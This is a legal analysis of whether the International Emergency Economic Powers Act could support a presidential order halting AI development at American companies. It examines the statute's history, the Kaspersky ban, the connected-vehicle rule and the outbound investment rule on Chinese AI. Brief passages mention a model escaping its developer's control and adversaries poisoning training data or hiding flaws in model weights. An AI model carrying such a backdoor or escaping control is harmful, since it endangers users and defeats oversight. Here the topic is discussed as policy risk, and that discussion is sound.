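# How far IEEPA technology rules show that a president could halt AI development at American firms

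## What IEEPA allows and what an AI halt would have to reach

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 federal law, lets the US president control economic transactions that have a foreign connection after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Most American sanctions programs are based on it. Since 2019, presidents have also used it to restrict what technology American companies buy, which foreign firms they fund and what data they share. These newer rules raise the possibility that a president could use IEEPA to order American companies to stop developing artificial intelligence. Whether the law could support such an order depends on how much of a foreign connection it requires and which parts of AI development have that connection.

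On August 23, 2019, during a trade war with China, President Donald Trump tweeted that American companies were "hereby ordered to immediately start looking for an alternative to China". He also told several US companies to search for and refuse deliveries of fentanyl from China. When the press questioned his authority, he cited IEEPA and declared the case closed.

When Trump "ordered" American firms to cut ties with China in 2019, he had declared no emergency over China, Miller (2019) reported for the Associated Press the next day in *China tariffs fuel Trump 'order' for firms to cut China ties*. Jennifer Hillman, a Georgetown law professor and former general counsel in the US Trade Representative's office, thought he could not invoke IEEPA because he had not met its "prerequisites", according to Manila Bulletin's *Trump aides downplay order to US companies to leave China*. Before using IEEPA,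 the president must declare a national emergency, send the declaration to Congress at once, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and specify which statutory powers he means to use. He must then issue a prohibition through an order or a regulation, usually an executive order that the Treasury's sanctions office carries out. Trump had done none of this, so no company had a legal duty to obey.

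Trump had a better case on substance. In *Presidential Authority to Ban Companies from Operating in China*, Karp, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) at the law firm Paul, Weiss concluded that his threat to bar US companies from business with China had "a serious basis" in the statute, though they expected lawsuits. Days after making the threat, Trump seemed to back away from it at the G7 summit, and his spokesperson then denied that he had. A ban on business with China is an easy case for IEEPA in one respect, since every transaction it covers has a Chinese side. There is no obvious foreign side when an American company trains a model in Texas for customers in Ohio.

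### The conditions in the statute

The first condition is that the president may act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy, under section 1701 of the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad, and the president must declare a national emergency over it. Using the powers against a new threat requires a new declaration.

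Presidents have met this test often and for long stretches, though it looks demanding on paper. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for Congress's research service, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) found that an IEEPA emergency lasts nearly nine years on average. The oldest, declared in 1979 over the taking of American embassy staff in Iran, is in its fifth decade. In their September 2025 update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 declarations, of which 46 were still in effect. Several target a kind of conduct, such as weapons proliferation or malicious hacking, rather than a country. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on such declarations, as Karp and colleagues note, so a company arguing that AI poses no "unusual" threat would start at a serious disadvantage.

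The words about the threat's source could matter more. If the president worries that a model built in California might escape its developer's control, the danger comes from an American company, and it is hard to see what "substantial part" of it lies abroad. The source is plainly foreign if the worry is that a foreign government will steal the model or that foreign users will use it as a weapon, and the order may still apply to the same California company. A competent government lawyer would therefore base the declaration on theft and foreign misuse.

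Once an emergency exists, section 1702(a)(1)(B) gives the president nine powers: to investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit. Congress added "block" in 2001 so that the government could freeze property while it was still investigating. Nobody under US jurisdiction may deal in blocked property without a license. "Direct" and "compel" let the president require people to act as well as to refrain from acting, which is roughly what Trump's fentanyl tweets attempted. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case concerned how much "regulate" covers. A separate paragraph lets the president demand records and sworn reports, so a president could ask an AI company about its foreign dealings long before ordering it to stop anything.

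The verbs in IEEPA apply to a long list of activities. The list includes buying, selling, importing and exporting property, but also holding it, using it, and exercising any right or privilege over it. If a piece of property falls within IEEPA, the president can therefore forbid its owner to switch it on, even if nothing crosses a border and nobody makes a sale.

So the reach of the president's power depends almost entirely on which property the act covers. The president may act only on "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Lawyers call such a required link to a foreign country or person a foreign nexus. The wording covers nationals of any foreign country, so on its face a Canadian pension fund's stake would count even if the emergency concerned China, although the order as a whole must still deal with the declared threat. The statute also does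 not define "interest". Section 1704 lets the president issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and courts have accepted broad definitions in cases over blocked charities.

The last condition is that either the person or the property must be subject to United States jurisdiction. An American AI company meets this condition by being American, so the condition does not protect it.

IEEPA binds Americans most reliably. When the Treasury puts a foreign arms dealer on its sanctions list, an American bank may no longer handle the dealer's payments and faces a penalty if it does. Miller gives the example of 1997, when the government used the act to block new investment in Burma. That measure restricted what Americans could do with their own money, and the foreign interest lay in the Burmese ventures they might have bought into. Whether IEEPA could reach an AI company's work therefore depends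 much more on whether there is a foreign interest in the property involved than on the company's nationality.

### What Congress took out in 1977

IEEPA descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents applied to purely domestic business. Section 5(b) of the 1917 act gave the president wartime control over foreign exchange, gold exports and transfers of credit, but exempted credits that related solely to transactions inside the United States.

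On March 6, 1933, in his first act as president, Franklin Roosevelt cited section 5(b) to close every bank in the country for four days. The country was not at war, and the transactions he suspended were mostly domestic. Herbert Hoover had considered the same step, and his attorney general had warned that its legality hung on a "shoe string", as Casey and colleagues recount. Congress fixed the legal problem three days after the proclamation. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes without printed copies. The law extended section 5(b) to peacetime emergencies and removed the exemption for domestic transactions.

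The bank closure is the closest historical parallel to an AI halt, because Roosevelt used this line of statutes to stop a domestic industry outright. It is weak evidence that a president could order such a halt, though, because his order exceeded the statute he cited and Congress ratified it afterwards. In August 1941, Roosevelt wanted to control consumer credit to fight inflation, so the government read "banking institution" to include shops that sold household goods on credit. The House Committee on International Relations, in *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), judged that this too appeared to exceed section 5(b), and noted that Congress again ratified it afterwards. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited American companies' direct investment abroad, relying on an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War.

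By the 1970s, section 5(b) of the 1917 act had become, in the House committee's words, "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" over domestic and international economic affairs. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-223* (1977) returned the act to wartime use by striking its words about peacetime emergencies, and created IEEPA as a narrower substitute. The committee wrote that the new powers would not include authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances". A footnote gave as examples the hoarding of gold by US citizens and the extension of consumer credit by US businesses. The Senate committee's report also listed purely domestic economic transactions among the things the president could not regulate.

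Those statements look like a strong barrier to an AI halt, though how strong depends on what Congress changed in the text to carry them out. The domestic measures of 1933 and 1941 relied on the clause on banks, which covered transfers of credit or payments through any banking institution, foreign or not. IEEPA keeps that clause but limits it to transfers that involve a foreign interest. Congress also dropped the language on hoarding gold and silver. The property clause already required a foreign interest under the old law, and Congress carried it over almost word for word. The committee said that the grant "basically parallels" section 5(b).

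A president's lawyers could argue that Congress knew where the domestic powers were, removed them, and left "any interest" alone. One witness, Andreas Lowenfeld of New York University, had told the subcommittee that section 5(b) gave the president virtually unlimited power over property and transactions provided there was "at least some foreign connection". They could add that Congress heard that description and did not require a stronger connection, and that a transaction with some foreign interest is not *purely* domestic, so the committee's words do not cover it.

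An AI company would answer that Congress wrote IEEPA to shrink presidential power, and that the committee wanted its scope "clearly limited to the regulation of international economic transactions". The footnote also helps the company, because it gives consumer credit as an example of something the new act would not touch. Many of the American businesses that extended consumer credit in the 1940s presumably had a foreign shareholder or supplier, so the committee could hardly have chosen that example if an incidental foreign link were enough for the act to apply.

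The statute's text favors the president, since Congress enacted the words "any interest" and a committee report is not law, but the statute's purpose favors the company. The dispute may never arise if the foreign interest is large and closely connected to what the government is controlling. It becomes serious when the government relies on a slight foreign interest to reach something otherwise entirely American.

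The committee also foresaw that presidents might stretch the law through definitions. It cited the 1941 reading of "banking institution" and proposed letting Congress veto individual regulations under the act. IEEPA has no such veto, and it still lets the president prescribe definitions.

### Exceptions, penalties and ways to end an emergency

Section 1702(b) bars the president from regulating four things "directly or indirectly". He cannot restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the ordinary transactions that go with travel. He cannot stop donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve suffering, unless he finds that they would seriously impair his response to the emergency, are a response to coercion, or would endanger American forces. And he cannot regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format,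 including films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds. Congress added this last protection in 1988 and widened it in 1994, but it does not cover exports that certain other laws already control, for instance to prevent weapons proliferation. A chatbot's written answer to a user in France looks a lot like information, while the file of numbers that makes up the model looks more like a product. The 1994 text was not written with either in mind. Courts have had to apply the exception to software platforms in the TikTok and WeChat cases.

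The informational-materials exception covers only imports and exports, so it may help a company that wants to keep serving foreign users but does little for one that wants to keep training a model in its own building. The second company's better defense is that no foreigner has an interest in the property.

A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the offending transaction, whichever is greater. The statute set the fixed sum at $250,000, and the Federal Register (2025) lists an inflation-adjusted figure of $377,700 from January 15, 2025. That figure still applies in 2026 because the White House budget office made no new adjustment after the government shutdown left the statistics agency without price data for October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.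 The fixed sum is trivial for a large AI developer, but if the offending transaction were a computing contract worth $1 billion, the maximum penalty would be $2 billion. Anyone who willfully violates an order also faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual faces up to 20 years in prison.

Complying is much safer, so a company would have strong reason to obey an order first and challenge it in court later. Under section 1702(a)(3), nobody is liable in court for what they do in good faith to follow an IEEPA order, so a developer that cut off paying customers on the president's instructions would have a defense if they sued. The developer might still seek compensation from the government for its losses. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the Iran hostage crisis, the Supreme Court upheld a broad set of IEEPA measures but left open whether Americans harmed by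 them could claim compensation for a taking of property. Karp and colleagues observe that such claims have generally failed in sanctions cases.

Congress can end an emergency only with the president's assent or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Originally, it could do so by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and doesn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, and in 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. He can therefore keep his emergency in force with the support of just over a third of one chamber. In 2019, Trump vetoed a resolution against the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Casey and colleagues found that, up to January 2024, no emergency under the modern rules had ended without the president's assent. An emergency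 does lapse on its anniversary if the president fails to renew it, though some experts regard the renewals as a formality.

The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance" before acting, report to it at once on why the circumstances amount to a foreign threat, and report again every six months. Opponents can use the record this creates, but these duties do not let anyone outside the White House stop the order. An AI company would realistically have to rely on how a court reads the property-interest condition and the exceptions.

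### The five acts of a halt

A halt order is a government order to stop training, internally using or offering a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time). It combines five commands: end foreign access to the model, end American access to it, stop the supply of chips, stop a training run, and stop the developer's own use of the model. IEEPA's condition applies to each separately. A useful example is a developer with American founders, its own data centers, some foreign investors and customers in many countries.

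IEEPA naturally fits an order ending foreign access to a model. A foreign customer who pays for an account has an interest in that contract, and providing the service abroad fits the statute's terms "exportation" and "dealing in." The company's best reply is the exception for informational materials, if a model's outputs count as information. Even then, the government may be able to use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a permanent statute separate from IEEPA that lets the Commerce Department control technology exports without a declared emergency. Cutting off foreign customers would cost the developer revenue, but the developer would still have the model and could keep working on its successor.

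The 1977 legislative history is an obstacle to using IEEPA to end American access. An American company selling a service to an American customer looks very much like an American shop extending credit to an American shopper, which was the committee's own example of what IEEPA leaves alone. To end that access, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the model or the service, most obviously through the company's foreign investors. But a shareholder owns a share of the company, and it takes a further argument to say that the shareholder therefore has an interest in each thing the company owns. A court would have reason to hesitate before accepting that argument, because almost every large American business has foreign shareholders and would then fall within IEEPA during an emergency.

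Chips are easier to reach, at least before delivery. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and by any reading, a foreign manufacturer has an interest in a chip it is shipping to an American buyer. The president could ban the import if he had declared a threat that the ban would plausibly address. Once the buyer has paid and taken delivery, the manufacturer's interest normally ends. An import ban would therefore limit growth in a developer's computing power but leave it free to run the chips it already owns. How quickly that slowed development would depend on how many chips the developer had in stock.

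To stop a training run, the government has to stop someone from using chips, data and electricity inside the United States. The statute lists "use" among the activities it covers, so the president's power depends on whether a foreign party has an interest in the property involved. That interest is easy to identify if the developer is training the model for a foreign client or on machines rented from a foreign company. Foreign companies may also hold rights in some of the training data. The government could perhaps forbid the use of that data, but the developer could then continue without it. If a company trains for itself, on machines and data it owns outright, the president has little basis for an order beyond the interests of any foreign shareholders.

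Internal use is the hardest of the five to reach. A developer can withdraw a model from sale and still have its own engineers use it, including to design the next model. That use involves no customer and no transfer across a border. IEEPA does not require a sale, so the president could in principle prohibit the "holding" or "use" of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But he would first have to show that a foreign country or national has an interest in those weights or in the machines that run them. A fear that foreigners might steal the weights helps to show where the threat comes from, but it does not meet that condition, because someone who has not yet taken the weights holds no interest in them.

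## The technology supply-chain program: Kaspersky and connected cars

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department used IEEPA to stop Kaspersky Lab, Inc., a Massachusetts company in a Russian-run group, from supplying antivirus software to Americans. Commerce acted under its program on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which covers almost any product for processing, storing or sending data. The same program restricts what goes into new American cars. Both measures stop companies in the United States from selling to American customers, which the 1977 legislative history seems at first to put outside IEEPA.

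### Executive Order 13873

Trump created the program with Executive Order 13873, which he signed on May 15, 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). He declared an emergency over foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in the technology Americans rely on. He attributed the threat to the "unrestricted acquisition or use in the United States" of technology from suppliers under those adversaries' influence. This wording addresses IEEPA's requirement that the threat come from abroad, because a foreign government could tamper with the equipment even if it is already running in an American office.

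The order bans a transaction only if it meets several conditions. Someone must acquire, import, transfer, install, deal in or use ICTS, and the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction. A foreign country or national must also have an interest in the property. Trump copied this condition from IEEPA and added that an interest in a contract to provide the technology is enough.

The order also has a supplier test, which IEEPA does not contain. The technology must have been designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a person whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, or who falls under its jurisdiction. Finally, the secretary of commerce must consult other agencies and find a serious risk of sabotage of American ICTS, a serious risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another "unacceptable risk" to national security or Americans'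 safety.

In the order, Trump defined a foreign adversary as any foreign government or private foreign person with a record of conduct significantly adverse to American security, and left it to the commerce secretary to name them. In January 2025 the list consisted of China (with Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, and Commerce was adding Macau by name. Trump used the same national emergency as a basis for his 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat.

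### What the rules cover

Commerce carries out the order through 15 C.F.R. Part 791. It published an interim rule in January 2021 and a final rule in December 2024, in the Federal Register as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*. An information and communications technology and services (ICTS) transaction is any act the order lists, including continuing activities such as software updates, repairs, data transmission and hosting apps for download. ICTS includes cloud computing. Commerce treats each new update or purchase as a new transaction, even if the underlying contract is older than the program, so it can stop an existing service as well as block a future sale.

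Some companies asked Commerce to limit "use" to the delivery of goods and services to American consumers, which would have left out research and testing. Commerce refused and left the word undefined, because it did not want to exclude any risky use. An AI developer that ran an adversary's model only for its own engineers would therefore still be using it under Part 791.

Commerce defined "importation" to exclude exports, and its definition of "dealing in" emphasizes technology coming into the United States. The program is therefore poorly suited to ending foreign access to an American AI model.

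Part 791 defines the property-interest condition broadly, as "any interest of any nature whatsoever, whether direct or indirect", which is close to the definition that the Treasury's sanctions office uses. One commenter objected that a foreigner's tangential, non-controlling interest could then expose a transaction to review. Commerce did not deny that such an interest would satisfy the condition, but replied in the Federal Register that the interest alone would not justify a review, because the technology must also come from an adversary-linked supplier. Commerce therefore relies almost entirely on the supplier test to limit the program.

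The supplier test is fairly broad too. A company meets it if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary country, or is incorporated there. A company based anywhere else, including the United States, meets it if adversary-linked persons have the power to decide important matters for it, whether or not they use that power. That power can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement. Technology also counts as adversary-supplied if an adversary-linked person merely operates, maintains or updates it. But Commerce assured employers that hiring Chinese nationals would not trigger a review without another sign of foreign control.

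Part 791 also lists technologies, and the final version includes artificial intelligence, advanced computing and semiconductors. The interim version exempted some products with fewer than a million users or sales. Commerce dropped those thresholds because a product with a few users in sensitive government jobs can still be a serious risk.

### How a review runs

The commerce secretary may open a review independently, on a referral from another agency or on a tip from a private company. Commerce can demand records and sworn statements from anyone, before, during or after a transaction, and can subpoena witnesses. A company that learns it is under review must preserve its records, normally for at least ten years after the final decision.

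If the secretary concludes that a transaction meets the tests, other agencies get 21 days to comment. The secretary may go ahead over their objections, but must give them 21 days' notice before sending the company an initial determination. The determination explains the facts and proposes either a ban or conditions under which the business could continue. If there are too many customers to identify, Commerce can send it to the supplier alone. American businesses that depend on the product might then hear nothing until the final decision, unless Commerce publishes a notice.

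The company has 30 days to reply, in up to 50 pages, and Commerce can extend that deadline by up to 30 days. The company may dispute the facts, show that circumstances have changed or propose its own conditions. It has no right to see the government's evidence, even the unclassified part. The secretary then asks the other agencies to agree, and they have 14 days to respond. After that, the secretary issues a final determination that bans the transaction, clears it or permits it with conditions. The final determination is due within 180 days of the initial one, but the secretary can extend that deadline.

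The comment, notice and reply periods add up to 86 days if everyone takes the full time and nobody gets an extension, and the investigation before them can take years. That is slow for an emergency halt. But Part 791 lets the secretary depart from these procedures if following all of them would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, so a government in a hurry would have an argument for skipping steps.

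### Kaspersky

The Kaspersky review took nearly three years. The Justice Department referred the company's American business to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce issued a subpoena in May 2022, met the company twice that year and sent it an initial determination in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in writing in January 2024, and the secretary signed the ban on June 14, 2024. The reasons appear in the *Final Determination* (2024) of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs the ICTS program.

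Jurisdiction was easy to establish because Kaspersky sold in America through a Massachusetts corporation. As evidence of a foreign interest, the bureau noted that a Russian company, AO Kaspersky Lab, held the intellectual property in the software, and that a British company headquartered in Moscow owned the Massachusetts corporation. It also noted that a Swiss subsidiary sold licenses to American users through the website, and that servers in Switzerland stored threat data from North American users.

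The bureau did not explain which of these facts would have been enough alone. By listing the Swiss connections, it suggested that the foreign interest need not belong to an adversary. It also counted a parent company's ownership as part of the foreign interest, which supports the government's side of the argument over shareholders. An AI developer with a few foreign investors would answer that owning an entire company is very different from owning 2% of it. The Kaspersky case does not settle whether small holdings count, because the Russian rights in the software probably met the condition on their own.

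Kaspersky did not deny that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction or had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. But it disputed the danger, arguing that staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals and that it had safeguards against malicious code. The bureau was unpersuaded because antivirus software works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can access everything on a computer. Russia could use that access to steal files or install malware. It could also have Kaspersky withhold an update from chosen customers, leaving them open to attack.

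The bureau based its published reasoning on what Russia could do with the software, so it did not have to show that Russia had already used it to attack an American customer. The bureau also considered it irrelevant whether Kaspersky's products were good at catching viruses. This is useful precedent for a government that wants to act against an AI product before anything goes wrong.

Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. The bureau rejected the staffing changes because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. It thought the technical measures were also inadequate because they left Kaspersky with deep access to customers' machines and control over updates.

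From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with US persons for the banned products. From September 29, it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its cloud-based threat network in the United States, and nobody in the country could resell the software or build it into another product. The ban on resale and integration applied to American companies with no Russian owner. For example, a Texas company that had designed a security device around Kaspersky's antivirus engine would have had to stop including the engine.

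The bureau did not order customers to delete the software, though antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. It exempted training, threat intelligence and advice that were purely informational or educational. It gave no reason for the exemption, but IEEPA's informational-materials exception might protect this kind of material.

The government has used IEEPA to end American access to a software product that people were relying on every day. But it acted against one supplier that a hostile government could command. The determination did not apply to American antivirus companies that sold similar products without Russian software.

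### Cars with foreign parts and foreign owners

The connected-vehicle rule extended the program from a single company to an industry. Order 13873 lets Commerce ban whole categories of transactions, and the department did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which took effect on March 17, 2025. The rule covers the hardware and software that let a car communicate by radio, including cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It also covers automated driving software that can do all the driving, at least in some settings.

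Importers may not knowingly bring in connectivity hardware from suppliers linked to China or Russia. Carmakers may not knowingly import or sell cars that contain connectivity or automated driving software from such suppliers. The software ban starts with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year. The rule does not cover vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds, but Commerce said it intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles such as buses.

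Suppose an American-owned carmaker builds a car in Michigan and sells it to a driver in Ohio. Under the rule, the sale is illegal if the carmaker knows that the car's automated driving software came from a Chinese supplier, even if nothing else in the transaction is foreign. Commerce is confident that IEEPA lets it forbid the sale of the whole car, not just the import of the software.

Chinese-owned carmakers face a broader ban. They may not sell new connected cars in the United States if the cars contain connectivity hardware or the covered software, even if every such part comes from an American supplier. Companies that assemble cars in the United States count as carmakers, so a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could not sell a car there with an American modem and American software. Since nearly every new car has some wireless connection, the ban effectively shuts these companies out of the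 market. Commerce's September 2024 proposal set the ban to start with model year 2027. Chinese-owned carmakers also may not offer commercial services, such as robotaxis, that use cars with automated driving.

The connected-car ban on Chinese-owned carmakers is a good precedent for closing a Chinese-owned AI lab's business in America, even if the lab designed its model in California. It is a much weaker precedent for acting against an American-owned lab, because the ban depends on who owns or controls the company.

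One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason not to cause a conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that many of the risks were "forward-looking" but wanted to act before the adversaries could exploit them. It also worried that automated driving can depend on a neural network, whose behavior nobody can trace to particular lines of code. A carmaker that buys such a system probably does not know all the data it was trained on, so an adversary could poison the data and make the car fail in chosen situations. Commerce could make nearly the same case about a Chinese language model.

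The rule has an exemption that bears on the shareholder question. At least 60 days before the first sale or import for each model year, carmakers and importers must declare that they have checked their supply chains and found no banned parts. They need not file this declaration if the only foreign interest in a transaction comes from a foreign person's shares in an American company, including publicly traded shares. Commerce would not need this exemption if it thought that a shareholding could never give a foreigner an interest in what the company sells.

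A president's lawyers could cite the exemption as evidence that almost any large American company meets the property-interest condition, but a court would have little reason to give it much weight. Commerce may have included the exemption only to remove doubt, and it used this reading to spare companies some paperwork, not to ban anything.

### Conditions as the price of permission

Commerce can also allow an otherwise prohibited transaction under certain conditions. Order 13873 lets it require measures that reduce the risk before it gives approval. Commerce rejected every measure that Kaspersky offered, but it included conditional approval in the car rule. A carmaker that needs a banned part can apply for a specific authorization, and Commerce will ask how the company would keep the Chinese or Russian government away from the part's design and supply. As conditions, Commerce can require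 outside audits, a full list of software components and regular reports, and it can amend or withdraw the authorization at any time.

An AI developer that depended on a Chinese component could find itself in the same position. To keep operating, it might have to let auditors test its model or restrict which employees could change it. If it broke a formal agreement to do so, it would face IEEPA's penalties, and Commerce could replace the agreement with a ban. Such agreements could give the government continuing influence over how a company works, which may be more useful than a single ban.

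The government could impose conditions only because the developer uses the adversary's component, though. The conditions have to address the risk that the adversary's technology creates, so Commerce would struggle to justify a general limit on the capabilities of the developer's models. A developer that disliked the terms could escape them by replacing the component.

### Where the program stands in late 2026

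The program's legal basis is secure for now. Presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year, and Trump extended it to May 2027 on May 11, 2026, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026). Under the rule's timetable, the software ban now applies to the model-year 2027 cars reaching dealers.

It is less clear how much the government still wants to use the program. In January 2025 Trump ordered the secretary of commerce to review the car rule and consider expanding ICTS controls, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. Since then, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that emit radio signals, has taken over some of the work. The lawyer Peter Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's many new rules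 raise serious questions about the purpose and future of Commerce's ICTS office.

TP-Link, a router maker with Chinese origins and a California headquarters, may be the leading supplier of wireless routers to American homes and small businesses, but it cannot sell its newest models in the country, according to Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026). The administration's March 2026 ban on foreign-made consumer routers prevents those sales. TP-Link offered to invest $1 billion in American manufacturing in return for an FCC exemption, according to Leong (2026) in *TP-Link Plans $1 Billion US Factory To Beat Ban*. Later in October the commission rebuffed the company again, this time alleging inaccurate documents and excessive power levels, according to Hill (2026) in *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear*.

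The TP-Link ban is therefore poor evidence about IEEPA, although it keeps an American-based company's products off the American market. The FCC can block a router without finding a foreign interest in anyone's property, because every router needs the agency's approval. An AI model needs no such approval because it emits no radio signal. If Commerce brought a case against TP-Link under Part 791, the company's California headquarters would not protect it. The case would depend on whether people in China controlled the company, or designed, made or updated its routers.

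### Two American AI companies

One hypothetical American company builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The company runs the model on its own servers and has no Chinese owners. A second hypothetical company, an American lab, trains its own model and uses no adversary-supplied technology, though it has some Canadian investors.

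| What Part 791 requires | Company using a Chinese open-weight model | Lab training its own model |
|---|---|---|
| A person or property under US jurisdiction | Yes | Yes |
| A listed technology | Yes, AI | Yes, AI |
| A foreign interest in the property | Probably, through the developer's copyright or license | Arguably, through the Canadian investors |
| Adversary-supplied technology | Yes | No |
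| An undue or unacceptable risk | The secretary would have to find one | Not enough without the supplier |

Kaspersky favors the government in the first example, because the bureau counted a Russian company's intellectual property as a foreign interest. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights usually keeps the copyright and releases the weights under a license, even if a generous one. A foreign interest would be harder to find if the developer had given up all its rights. The company would also argue that a file of weights is informational material, whose import the president may not regulate.

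The government would find it harder to identify a risk than it did with Kaspersky. The Chinese developer has no continuing access to the American servers and sends no updates, so the government could not cite the threat of a hostile update. It would have to fall back on the car rule's argument about poisoned training data. A hidden flaw in the weights could survive in the American product, and nobody could find it by reading the code.

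The car rule's exemption for open-source software might not help the company. It covers software whose human-readable source code is available in full, and a file of weights may not meet that condition. It also excludes open-source software that a company has modified for proprietary purposes and not shared, so it would not cover a company that adapted a Chinese model and kept the result secret. The exemption applies only to the car rule. Part 791 as a whole has no open-source exemption, and Commerce rejected a request to exclude transactions involving information in the public domain.

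If the secretary found an unacceptable risk, the ban could cover selling the product to Americans, using it inside the company and training it further, since all of these involve using the Chinese weights. Heavily modifying the model might not avoid the ban, because the Kaspersky ban covered products that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". But the American company could rebuild its product on a different model, so the ban would stop the use of one technology without halting the company's AI work.

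Section 791.103(b)(2) requires technology supplied by a foreign adversary, and a lab that trains its own model has none. The secretary must end a review after finding that this element is missing. The lab's foreign investors and Chinese employees do not meet the requirement, and neither do chips from Taiwan, which is not on the list of adversaries. The result would change if a Chinese investor gained the power to make important decisions for the lab. It might also change if the lab's data center contained Chinese networking equipment, but the natural remedy would be to remove the equipment, and training could then resume.

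This gap protects the lab only while the president keeps the supplier test. Anyone who suggests that Order 13873 could support limits on access to an American model has to get around that test. Trump wrote it into the order, and a president could remove it or issue a separate order that relied on IEEPA's text alone. Commerce's answer to the worried commenter would then no longer apply, but the government would have to persuade a court that an interest as slight as a Canadian fund's shares gives the president power over everything the lab does.

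## The outbound investment rule on Chinese AI and chips

The supply-chain program controls technology entering the United States. In August 2023, President Joe Biden used IEEPA to control American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The Treasury's rule under his order bars Americans from funding Chinese developers of AI models that exceed a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. So a federal rule based on IEEPA already contains a compute threshold for AI, although it limits investment rather than training.

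### An emergency over Chinese progress

Biden declared the emergency on August 9, 2023, in Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. He found that "countries of concern" were pursuing long-term strategies to advance technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. He named only China, along with Hong Kong and Macau.

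IEEPA requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, but Biden wanted to stop conduct by Americans. He therefore named China's technological progress as the threat and found that certain American investments "risk exacerbating this threat". He was less worried about the money than about what tends to come with it, such as managerial help, prestige and introductions to talented staff and other investors.

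A president could adapt that finding to an AI halt by declaring that training more powerful models at home risks worsening the threat of foreign theft or misuse. He would still need a foreign interest in the property he wanted to control. Biden's investment rule easily met that requirement, because an American who invests in a Chinese company is dealing in property that Chinese people own or have issued.

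### Whom and what the rule covers

The Treasury published its rule, 31 C.F.R. Part 850, in November 2024 as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, and it took effect on January 2, 2025. It applies to every U.S. person, which means American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States.

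The rule covers six kinds of deal by a U.S. person: buying shares or a right to acquire them later, converting such a right into shares, making a loan that gives the lender a share of profits or a board seat, starting or expanding operations in China, forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner, and taking a stake in a foreign investment fund that is likely to put money into Chinese technology companies. It does not cover ordinary bank loans.

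The other side of the deal must be a "covered foreign person", normally a Chinese person or company that works on one of the listed technologies. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, has its headquarters or main office there, or is at least half owned by Chinese persons. A company from elsewhere is also covered if it has a stake in, a board seat at or contractual power over such Chinese businesses, and those businesses account for more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs.

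The ownership test has no exception for companies in America. An AI lab in California that is 60% Chinese-owned would be a covered foreign person if it trained a large enough model, and Americans could not buy shares in it. The lab could continue training with money from elsewhere.

The Treasury exempted many ordinary investments from the rule. Americans may buy publicly traded shares and index funds, and may put up to $2 million into a fund as passive partners. They may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company if it then ceases to be a covered foreign person. Employees may accept shares as pay. The exceptions for shares and funds do not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. The Treasury can also exempt an individual deal in the national interest and attach binding conditions.

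The rule bans some covered deals and allows others if the investor reports them within 30 days of closing. In chips, it bans deals with companies that make design software, advanced manufacturing equipment, or the most advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 nanometers or below. Deals with designers and makers of simpler chips need only a report. The rule also bans nearly all investment in quantum computing.

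### The compute thresholds for AI

Part 850 defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The definition also covers any software or hardware that runs on such a system. The US Treasury did not want to include companies whose AI had only consumer or other harmless civilian uses, so it narrowed the rule by purpose and by training compute.

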